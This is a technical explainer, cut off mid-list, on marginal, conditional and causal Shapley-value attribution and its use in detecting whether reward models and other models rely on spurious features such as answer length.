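# Causal and marginal feature attribution for detecting a model's reliance on spurious features

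## What reliance on a spurious feature is, and how Shapley values divide credit

Feature attribution methods explain an output of a trained machine-learning model, such as a predicted price, by assigning each input a number for its share in that output. Many popular methods compute Shapley values, which come from a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Attributions can be used to detect that a model has learned a shortcut, meaning that its output depends on something that merely accompanied the right answer in training. Versions of the Shapley method differ in how well they can detect shortcuts because they substitute different values for the inputs they leave out.

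The models at issue are policies and reward models. A policy takes a description of the current situation and returns an action, or a probability for each available action. A robot controller is a policy, and so is a chatbot, whose situation is the conversation so far and whose actions are the next pieces of text. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses of which an annotator preferred one. In the usual formulation, the Bradley-Terry model, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also adopts, the gap between two scores fixes the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for the prompt $q$:

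$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid q) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(q,y_1)-r(q,y_2))}}$$

Developers then train a policy to produce responses with high scores, so an error in the reward model can carry over into the policy.

### Three questions about long answers

Suppose someone notices that the answers a reward model scores highest tend to be long. People easily run together three questions about this:

- The model question: does the model's output depend on this input? To find out, change the length of an answer, keep everything else about it the same, and check whether the score moves.
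- The world question: does the feature make the answer right? Length would have to contribute something to the quality of the answer.
- The data question: does the feature predict the target in the data? Here it is enough that annotators chose the longer answer more often than not, for whatever reason.

A model *relies* on a feature if changing that feature while holding the other inputs fixed changes the model's output. A feature is *spurious* if it predicts the target in the training data but has no part in what makes the answer right. Neither property implies the other, because reliance is about the model, while spuriousness is about the task and its data. Shapley values divide up a model's output, so at best they can reveal reliance. Someone who understands the task still has to judge whether the feature is spurious.

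The data question has a fairly clear answer for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers findings from several groups that longer responses are over-represented among the ones annotators chose. The world question is harder to answer, because length is spurious for some tasks and not for others. Padding the solution to a school arithmetic problem does not make it more correct, but on some prompts annotators do want the longer response. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on those prompts.

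Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five reward models rely on answer length. They took problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, and had a language model write three answers to each: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded, but none of the five did. An older model built on the DeBERTa network did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models penalised padding, so a concise incorrect answer could score higher than a padded correct one. The developers of those newer models had curated their training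 data to remove the preference for long answers, but this evidently did not make the models indifferent to length.

A correlation between score and length does not show whether the model relies on length either. *PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic training dataset, analyzes 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. Length and reward correlate at 0.31, and the longest candidate wins on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor in the scores. That may be right, but similar figures would also come from a model that never responds to length, if good answers happen to be a little longer, or from a model that rewards length heavily while some other feature of long answers lowers their scores.

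Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, write the difference down. Let $W$ be 1 if a response has some attribute and 0 if it lacks it. The naive measure compares average rewards in the two groups:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W=0]$$

What one wants is the average change in reward when the attribute of a response changes and nothing else does:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))]$$

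Here $X$ is the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the same response with and without the attribute. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, the naive measure attributes the effect of the typos to sentiment, and it can show a large effect for a reward model that is insensitive to sentiment. In practice, though, it is hard to change only one attribute. A language model that rewrites a text for sentiment tends to fix the typos too, and the padded answers of Fein and colleagues may have the same problem. Reber and colleagues compare each rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite, hoping that these side effects cancel.

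The inputs of a language reward model are pieces of text, and length is a property of all of them together. An attribution method divides the output among the inputs the researcher lists, so length can receive credit only if it is listed as an input. The arithmetic is easiest with a toy reward model that has two inputs, one that is 1 for a correct answer and one that is 1 for a long answer.

### The Shapley formula and its axioms

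Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the original problem with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. What one employee adds depends on who else is there. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every group of colleagues she might join. For a model, the features are the employees. A coalition $S$ is the set of inputs that keep their observed values, and the value function $v(S)$ is the rule that gives the model's expected output for that coalition. With $d$ features in the full set $N$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

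$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket holds what feature $i$ adds to the coalition $S$. The fraction in front, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain, is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when all the features arrive in random order. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

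$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, which for a model is its output on this input minus its average output. Under symmetry, two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same attribution. A feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero under the null player axiom. Under linearity, if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

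The proof starts with a simple game that has value 1 if every member of a group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Everyone outside $T$ is a null player and gets zero credit. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets $1/|T|$. Every value function that assigns zero to the empty coalition is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its attributions.

The four axioms constrain how $\phi$ depends on the value function $v$, which the researcher has to construct, and they place no conditions on the model itself. This matters most for the null player axiom. A feature that the model doesn't use is guaranteed zero credit only if it also has no effect on $v$, and some value functions do depend on features the model doesn't use.

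Computing Shapley values exactly also requires a value of $v$ for each of the $2^d$ coalitions, which is over a million for twenty features. KernelSHAP, the best-known approximation, estimates the attributions by weighted regression on a sample of coalitions.

### What goes in place of a missing input

Unlike a company, which can open with half its staff, most models cannot produce an output from half their inputs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) concludes from this that a convention is needed for handling removed features. For example, the toy reward model has no score for a long response whose correctness is unknown. The value function specifies what to use in place of the missing feature.

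The crudest option is to use one fixed reference input. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ to show how much the attributions depend on that reference. This could be a reward model that rewards length only when the answer is correct. With the reference $(0,0)$, the output rises from 0 to 1 only when both features take their input values, so each gets ½. With the reference $(1,0)$, the model and its output are the same, but the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the reference.

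Averaging over the data avoids choosing one arbitrary reference, but we still have to choose which average to use. Let the toy reward model give 4 points for a correct answer and 2 for a long one, so that $f = 4c + 2l$. Suppose that 40% of the answers in the data are correct and long, 40% are wrong and short, 10% are correct and short, and 10% are wrong and long. Half of all answers are correct, half are long, and the average score is 3. A correct, long answer scores 6, so its attributions for correctness and length must add up to 3, the difference from the average.

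One way is to fill in the missing input from the whole dataset, whatever the known input happens to be. If the method knows only that the answer is correct, it treats the answer as long half the time, and $v(\{c\}) = 4 + 1 = 5$. If it knows only that the answer is long, $v(\{l\}) = 2 + 2 = 4$. So

$$\phi_c = \tfrac{1}{2}(5-3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6-4) = 2, \qquad \phi_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(4-3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6-5) = 1$$

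These are marginal Shapley values. For a linear model, each one is the feature's coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean, here 4 × 0.5 and 2 × 0.5 (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*).

The other way is to fill in the missing input using only the answers in the data that match the known input. Of the correct answers, 80% are long, so $v(\{c\})$ rises to 5.6. Of the long answers, 80% are correct, so $v(\{l\})$ is 5.2. The formula now gives conditional Shapley values of 1.7 for correctness and 1.3 for length. Length gains 0.3 points because long answers tend to be correct, even though the model still adds 2 points for length.

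### Observing a variable and setting it

A third way to fill the slot requires some vocabulary from the study of causation. A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly causes. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and some random noise. Observing that a variable has a certain value means picking out the cases where it happens to have that value, whereas setting the variable means forcing it to take that value regardless of its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator represents setting. $do(X = x)$ deletes the arrows into $X$, fixes $X$ at $x$ and lets the variables downstream of $X$ change accordingly. $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ is then the average of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happens to be $x$, and $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)]$ is the average of $Y$ when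 $X$ is set to $x$.

In a chain, one variable causes a second, which causes a third. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of season, temperature and bike rentals. Learning that it is winter lowers one's estimate of the temperature, and making it winter would lower the temperature itself, so observing a variable and setting it agree about its effects. They differ about its causes, because a cold day is evidence of winter but cooling the air in July would not change the season.

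In a common cause, or fork, one variable causes two others, which then correlate although neither affects the other. A careful writer may both get more answers right and write more. Seeing that an answer is long then makes it likelier to be correct, while padding an answer does nothing for it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through a case with three inputs $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ that share a hidden cause and jointly determine $Y$. Setting the first gives

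$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1,x_2,x_3]\; p(x_2,x_3)\; dx_2\, dx_3$$

The average for observing $X_1$ uses $p(x_2,x_3 \mid x_1)$ instead of $p(x_2,x_3)$. Setting $X_1$ removes the dependence between $X_1$ and the other two inputs but keeps the dependence between $X_2$ and $X_3$.

A collider is a variable caused by two others. Even if the two causes are independent, they can correlate among cases selected by the collider. Suppose half of all answers are correct and, independently, half are long, and a dataset keeps only answers that are correct, long, or both. Every short answer it keeps is then correct, but only half of the long ones are. A model trained on this dataset could learn that brevity signals correctness, which is false of answers in general, and changing an answer's length would not change whether it is correct.

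We often cannot determine from the data alone which of these causal structures generated it. Heskes and colleagues constructed four causal models of two features, including a chain and a common cause, that all generate the same data distribution.

### Two meanings of "interventional"

An obvious name for a method that sets variables is "interventional", and researchers have given that name to two different things. The disagreement is about what the intervention acts on. Janzing and colleagues separate the true feature of an object in the world from the number that somebody feeds into the model. Overwriting the number changes nothing in the world, and it changes none of the other numbers. The left-out inputs therefore keep their ordinary joint distribution, and the do-operator yields the marginal value function:

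$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

where $Y$ is the model's output and $\bar S$ is the set of left-out inputs. The derivation needs no knowledge of how the features cause one another. "Interventional" in this sense means marginal, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues use it so, with "observational" for conditional. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) still does, and describes this value function as the most common one.

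SHAP, the most famous software package for these attributions, follows the same usage. Its explainer for tree-based models has an option called "interventional", which draws the missing values from a background dataset. The documentation cites the paper by Janzing and colleagues for this option and recommends a background dataset of 100 to 1,000 rows. Under the setting "auto", a user who supplies no background data gets a different value function, which follows the training examples down the branches of the trees. Sarpong and Commey classify this function as a form of conditional expectation. Two people can therefore run the same explainer on the same model and get different variants without choosing either.

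Other authors apply the intervention to the features in the world. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) define "Interventional Shapley" using the do-operator, so the result depends in general on how the features cause one another. They treat marginal Shapley values as a special case. The "interventional value function" of Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, also requires a causal graph, which they learn from data. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) defines causal SHAP by an "interventional expectation", but notes that parts of the literature use "interventional" for a method that draws each missing feature independently from its own distribution. That method is not quite the marginal one, which keeps the correlations among the missing features.

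Heskes and colleagues called their graph-based version "causal" because "interventional" was already taken. Chen, Covert and colleagues later chose "marginal" over "interventional" to avoid the ambiguity. With "conditional" for the remaining variant, all three have distinct names.

| Name | Source of the values for left-out inputs | Other names | Credit in the toy example (correctness, length) |
|---|---|---|---|
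| Marginal Shapley values | Their joint distribution, regardless of the coalition | Interventional | 2 and 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | Their distribution given the coalition's observed values | Observational | 1.7 and 1.3 |
| Causal Shapley values | Their distribution after someone sets the coalition's features in the world, according to a causal graph | do-Shapley, interventional | 2 and 1 with a common cause; 2.3 and 0.7 if correctness causes length; 1.4 and 1.6 if length causes correctness |

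The causal row has three entries because the 80% overlap between correct and long answers is consistent with all three graphs. Writers may add an explanation once they have the right answer, or writing out more steps may help them find it. The credit for length ranges from 0.7 to 1.6 depending on the graph, although the reward model adds the same 2 points for a long answer under all three.

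## Marginal and conditional attribution in theory

KernelSHAP is the default way to estimate Shapley values for a model of any type. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it, along with the name SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. KernelSHAP needs only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, so it works on both neural networks and decision trees. The original paper describes the algorithm only briefly. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) restates it in full, drawing largely on correspondence with Lundberg.

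### How KernelSHAP computes an attribution

Suppose a model $f$ has $d$ inputs and someone wants to explain its output for the input $x$. KernelSHAP goes through four steps:

1. Draw a coalition $S$, the set of inputs that will keep their values from $x$.
2. Take $K$ rows of background data, normally from the training set, and overwrite the columns in $S$ with the values from $x$. Each row is now a hybrid of $x$ and some other case.
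3. Run the model on the hybrids and average the outputs:

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_S, x^k_{\bar S})$$

4. After doing this for many coalitions, fit a linear regression that predicts $\hat v(S)$ from which inputs belong to $S$. The coefficient of input $i$ is its attribution $\phi_i$.

The regression minimises

$$\sum_{S} k(S)\Big(\hat v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad k(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

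The weight $k(S)$ is the Shapley kernel. It is largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full, which show most directly what an input does alone or adds to all the others. With ten inputs, each coalition of one has a weight of 0.1, while each of the 252 coalitions of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The formula gives an infinite weight for the empty and full coalitions, so the software either uses a huge number, such as a million, or forces $\phi_0$ to equal the average output and all the coefficients, including $\phi_0$, to add up to $f(x)$.

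Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all $2^d$ coalitions with these weights returns exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP saves time by sampling coalitions with probabilities proportional to the kernel and weighting the samples equally. Even so, one explanation with 2,000 coalitions and 100 background rows requires 200,000 runs of the model.

The variants differ in step 2, where the left-out values are filled in, but the regression works the same way for all of them. KernelSHAP draws its background rows regardless of $S$, which makes the result marginal. Lundberg and Lee, however, define SHAP values using the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z_S]$. They then assume that the features are independent, which turns the conditional average into the marginal one, and present this as an optional simplification.

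KernelSHAP is defined as a conditional method, but it relies on an approximation that gets worse as features become more correlated. Aas and colleagues tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues replied that KernelSHAP should keep the approximation and drop the conditional definition, which they considered wrong.

### The argument for marginal values

The argument depends on distinguishing an object's true features from the numbers that go into the model. Overwriting one of those numbers leaves the others unchanged, even if what the model predicts is a cause of the features. With a conditional average, some of the change in output comes from other inputs that correlate with the fixed one.

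Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has two binary inputs and ignores the second, $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. The two value functions differ for only one coalition:

| Coalition | Conditional value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ only | $x_1$ | 1/2 |
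| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

Knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so under the conditional rule the second input alone is enough to predict the output. Its attribution is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x_1 - x_1\big) = \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}$$

Under the conditional rule, the unused input's attribution is never zero. When both inputs are 1, each gets 1/4, so the attributions don't show which one the model uses. Under the marginal rule, both bracketed terms are zero, so the unused input gets zero and the first input gets the full 1/2.

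For someone looking for spurious features, this is a false alarm caused by the method itself. More data would not remove it, because the calculation already uses the exact distribution.

In one of the same paper's numerical tests on linear models, Janzing and colleagues took a smartphone dataset with 561 features and 10,299 rows, drew four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. They compared each attribution with the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and concluded that marginal values are the better choice. The test supports this conclusion less than it appears to, because for a linear model that product is the marginal Shapley value. The test therefore measures how far conditional values are from marginal ones but cannot show which are right, so the argument for marginal values depends on the example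 with the unused input.

Marginal values can give different attributions to two inputs that have the same value and that the model treats identically, as Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019). In their example, as Janzing and colleagues recount it, the model adds two independent inputs, each of which is either 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. When both are 2, their attributions are $1-p$ and $1-q$, which are 0.1 and 0.5 if $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a violation of symmetry. Conditional values give the same attributions here because the inputs are independent.

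Janzing and colleagues answer that the attributions explain a deviation from the average output, and a feature value close to its mean contributes little to that deviation. That seems right, but it means a single explanation can miss a spurious feature. The size of an attribution depends on both how strongly the model responds to a feature and how unusual the feature's value is. In a linear model, a spurious feature at exactly its average value gets zero attribution, however large its coefficient is.

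### Inputs that the data never contains

Aas and colleagues instead want $v(S)$ to resemble the model's output when one knows only the features in $S$. The conditional expectation is the best guess at that output by squared error. Features in real data are rarely independent, and in their view a method that assumes independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

Another objection is that the hybrids in step 2 break the dependence between features, which means running the model on impossible data points (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019, cited in Chen and colleagues' *True to the Model or True to the Data?*). In medical records, a hybrid row could combine a toddler's age with an adult's weight. The training data contain no such rows to constrain the model's output, so its behaviour on them is extrapolation and may be arbitrary.

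The two-input example shows how much this can matter. Keep the data in which both inputs are always equal, and let the model output 0 for $(0,0)$ and 1 for $(1,1)$. Call its outputs on the two combinations that never occur $a = f(1,0)$ and $b = f(0,1)$. For the input $(1,1)$, the marginal attributions work out to

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{a-b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{a-b}{4}$$

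The division of credit depends only on $a - b$, and no training example constrains either number. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ gives the model that ignores its second input. Setting $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ gives the same attributions, ½ and 0, but this model does rely on the second input, which raises the output by 1 when $x_1 = 0$ and lowers it by 1 when $x_1 = 1$. Its attribution is 0 because these two effects cancel in the average.

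More generally, a marginal explanation can be misleading about how a model uses real data if the model behaves differently on off-distribution inputs.

Conditional values avoid this problem because exact conditional averages involve only combinations that occur, but they cannot distinguish models that agree on the data. In the example, every choice of $a$ and $b$ yields conditional attributions of ¼ and ¼. If one input is the feature that makes an answer right and the other is spurious, a model that uses only the first and a model that uses only the second receive identical explanations. A search for spurious features is supposed to find this difference, but the models' outputs differ only on inputs where the two features differ, and the training data contains no such inputs.

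Some off-distribution inputs can occur in deployment and others can't. A toddler with an adult's weight will never occur. A short correct answer may be missing from the training data but still appear after deployment, where the model's score for it matters a great deal. Marginal sampling includes both kinds of input in the same average.

Conditional values are also harder to compute, because they require estimating the distribution of the left-out inputs for every coalition. Chen and colleagues list options including a multivariate normal distribution, an empirical distribution and an autoencoder neural network. Using only the matching rows of the data, as Sundararajan and Najmi do, often gives plausible combinations a probability of zero even in large samples. Sarpong and Commey describe Frye and colleagues' proposal to fill in realistic values with a generative model, and note that the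 user must then verify that model too.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on what one wants to know. They describe marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data".

Their first example is a linear model, $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, with normally distributed inputs of mean zero. At the input $(1,1,1)$, the marginal attributions are 1, 2 and 3 regardless of the correlations. The conditional attributions are the same if the inputs are independent. If the second and third inputs have correlation $\rho$ and the first is independent of both, the Shapley formula gives conditional attributions of $1$, $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. At a correlation of 0.9, the second and third inputs therefore get attributions of 2.45 and 2.55, although their coefficients are 2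 and 3. Higher correlation also made the sampled estimates of the conditional values converge more slowly.

One experiment on real data used NHANES, a US health survey, to predict death within five years for 25,535 people. The linear model had four inputs: age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The experiment also computed attributions for body mass index, which the model did not use. Its marginal value was zero, but its conditional value was nonzero, which reduced the credit given to the other features.

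Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional attribution to check whether a model depends on a sensitive feature through its correlates, even though the developers excluded that feature. They add that a plain correlation analysis can also expose the connection. In this report's terms, the model does not rely on body mass index. The attribution shows that the inputs it does rely on carry information about body mass index.

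In the next example, the researchers trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set up to ten of them to the average value, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell far more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was guaranteed because the log odds of a logistic regression are linear in the features, so setting a feature to its mean lowers them by exactly its marginal Shapley value. The top ten features in the conditional ranking include some that the model hardly uses. The experiment therefore proves little, but it illustrates why reliance matters in practice, because an applicant who changes a feature with no weight in the model gets no closer to a loan.

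For the opposite case, they took gene expression data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise, and fitted a Lasso model. Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, and it tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest. When they ranked genes by average attribution, the conditional values recovered more of the 40 true genes at each position in the list than the marginal values did, and both did better than a random order.

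Lasso sometimes keeps the wrong member of a group of correlated features. Conditional attribution then gives some credit to the right one, even though the model ignores it. This helps a biologist looking for candidates for the next experiment, but it misleads an auditor who wants to know which features the model uses.

Another solution was to use an Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients and so makes the model itself spread its weight over correlated genes. Marginal values for an Elastic Net recovered more true genes than marginal values for a Lasso and did about as well as the conditional approach. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours on a 2018 laptop.

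Not everyone accepts this division of labour. On Chen and colleagues' reading, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) suggested that the existence of two rival versions is an irreconcilable problem for Shapley-value explanations. That objection is fair when the aim is to measure a feature's "importance" in general. It is weaker when the aim is to detect reliance, because the two versions can then be judged by whether they give credit to an input the model does not use. A version that does so is measuring something other than reliance.

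Sarpong and Commey extend the point beyond Shapley values in their July 2026 taxonomy of 105 works on additive attribution. They trace the differences among methods to five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path from reference to input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing a quantity back through a network. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues in which six methods' explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5.

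Before treating such a disagreement as a finding, they recommend checking that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, that both use the same value function and reference, and that sampling error is small. Their checklist for publications therefore includes stating the value function explicitly. For tree models on tabular data, they suggest reporting marginal values by default and discussing conditional values where features are correlated for structural reasons.

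### Near-duplicate inputs

Two inputs that nearly always agree make the difference between the versions as large as it can get. Let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$ in the training data, and suppose the target rises by 6 for each unit. A linear model $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ fits perfectly whenever $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 6$. The data fix the sum and say nothing about the split. For an input where both features are one unit above their mean, the attributions are:

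| Fitted model | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| $6x_1$ | 6 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| $6x_2$ | 0 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| $3x_1 + 3x_2$ | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| $10x_1 - 4x_2$ | 10 and −4 | 3 and 3 |

All four models make the same predictions on the training data. Which one the developers get depends partly on the penalty. A penalty on squared coefficients favours the even split, since $3^2 + 3^2$ is the smallest sum of squares of any split. A Lasso penalty is the same for all splits with no negative coefficient, so when the inputs are near-copies, a little noise can determine which one Lasso keeps.

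If the copy is imperfect, the data contain some information about how the effect is split between the two inputs, but only in the few rows where the inputs differ. In ordinary least squares with standardised inputs, the standard error of $\beta_1 - \beta_2$ is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)}$ times that of $\beta_1 + \beta_2$. At a correlation of 0.99, this factor is about 14, so the training data can determine the combined effect well and leave the split almost undetermined.

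Marginal values reproduce whatever division between the features the model happened to learn. If $x_1$ is the genuine feature and $x_2$ the spurious one, values of 6 and 0 mean that the model will follow the genuine feature when the two disagree, and values of 0 and 6 mean that it will follow the spurious one. This is useful to know about one trained model, but another training run on the same data may learn a different division. A value of 0 for the spurious feature in one model is therefore no evidence that the data are free of the spurious correlation.

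Aas and colleagues propose reporting a single attribution for a group of dependent features. Here the group would get 6 for every model in the table, so the attribution would not show whether a model uses the spurious feature.

### What an attribution can prove about reliance

Even once the value function is settled, it isn't obvious what one can infer from the attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of clinical trials in which Shapley values close to zero were taken to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorems show that this inference is invalid in general.

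They treat the matter as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the attribution of feature $j$ at the input $x$ and must decide whether the model's output responds when that feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. Sensitivity is the probability of flagging a model that does respond, and specificity is the probability of clearing a model that does not. Both are worst cases over all the models under consideration. For any attribution method that is "complete" and "linear", the theorem states that

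$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The bound limits a test's guaranteed sensitivity and specificity to a total of 100%, which flipping a coin achieves. A test that catches at least 90% of responsive models can therefore guarantee no more than 10% specificity. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

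A model with a single input feature shows why this is possible. The feature's attribution has to be $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, the output minus the average output. Because the average depends on the model's behaviour elsewhere, a model can be flat around $x$ and have a large attribution, or steep at $x$ and have an attribution of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any number, some model has that behaviour and that number as its attribution. The proof requires continuous inputs, some background data outside the interval of interest, and a class of models flexible enough to vary outside that interval, such as neural networks of moderate size.

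Worst cases can be rare, so the paper also analyzes averages. For the one-input models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ normally distributed and a mild condition on the background data, the attribution at $x = 1$ differs in sign from the local slope between a quarter and half of the time.

The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and explained 20 test examples for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and counted the model as sensitive to that feature if the output varied more than it did for 80% of features. SHAP identified these features about as well as random guessing. The plain gradient and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. Limits from 1% to 50% gave similar results.

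For spurious features, though, the theorems rule out less than their title suggests. They concern a model's behaviour near one input, whereas a model may rely on a feature anywhere in the input space. If a model ignores a feature, that feature's exact marginal value is zero for every case. A non-zero exact value therefore proves that the output depends on the feature for some combination of values, though perhaps one that never occurs in real data. A tiny non-zero KernelSHAP estimate does not prove this, because the estimates contain sampling error. Nor does a value of zero prove that the model ignores the feature, as the binary model with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ showed. The sign and size of an attribution are also poor guides to how a particular change in the feature would affect the output.

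The theorem does not apply to linear models, since their marginal values reveal the coefficients wherever a feature differs from its mean. It also does not apply to conditional values for correlated features, but only because they fail its linearity condition. In $f = x_1$, the second input contributes nothing to the sum but still gets credit. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as a proof that no method can have all of a short list of desirable properties at once. This is looser than the claim about inference that Bilodeau and colleagues prove.

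Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly by changing the feature, holding the other inputs fixed, running the model, and repeating this many times. For a single suspected feature, this test matches the definition of reliance and needs no rule for dividing credit. But the user must already suspect a particular feature and decide how far to change it, and the altered inputs may be just as far from the data as KernelSHAP's hybrids.

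## Attribution methods that use a causal graph

Computing marginal and conditional Shapley values requires only a model and a dataset. Other attribution methods also require a causal graph, which shows which features cause which, and most use it to credit features for indirect influence. For example, the season affects bike rentals partly by changing the temperature. If a model predicts rentals from the temperature alone, marginal values give the season no credit, even though the predictions fall every winter.

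### Causal Shapley values

The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues use the ordinary Shapley formula with a different value function. For a coalition $S$, it is the model's average output when someone sets the features in $S$ to their observed values in the world:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \int f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\; P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S))\; dX_{\bar S}$$

Causal values differ from marginal and conditional values only in the distribution they use for the left-out features $X_{\bar S}$. Marginal values use $P(X_{\bar S})$, and conditional values use $P(X_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$. For causal values, the distribution of a left-out feature depends on the coalition only if something in the coalition causes that feature.

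Suppose the features arrive in some order and $S$ contains those that come before feature $i$. Setting feature $i$ can change the output in two ways: the model receives a new value for input $i$, and the features that $i$ causes may change too. Heskes and colleagues separate these effects with an intermediate step, in which the model receives $x_i$ but the other features behave as if nobody had set it. If $R$ stands for the features that come after $i$, the contribution $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ is the sum of a direct and an indirect effect:

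$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(X_S = x_S, X_i = x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

Marginal values contain only direct effects. Their calculation draws $X_R$ from the same distribution for every coalition, so the two averages in the indirect effect cancel.

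### One model under four causal graphs

Heskes and colleagues apply this to a linear model that ignores one of its two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = \beta x_2$. Both features have mean zero, and the average of $X_2$ among cases with $X_1 = x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. Four causal graphs fit these data:

- Chain: $X_1$ causes $X_2$. The features could be season and temperature, with bike rentals as the output.
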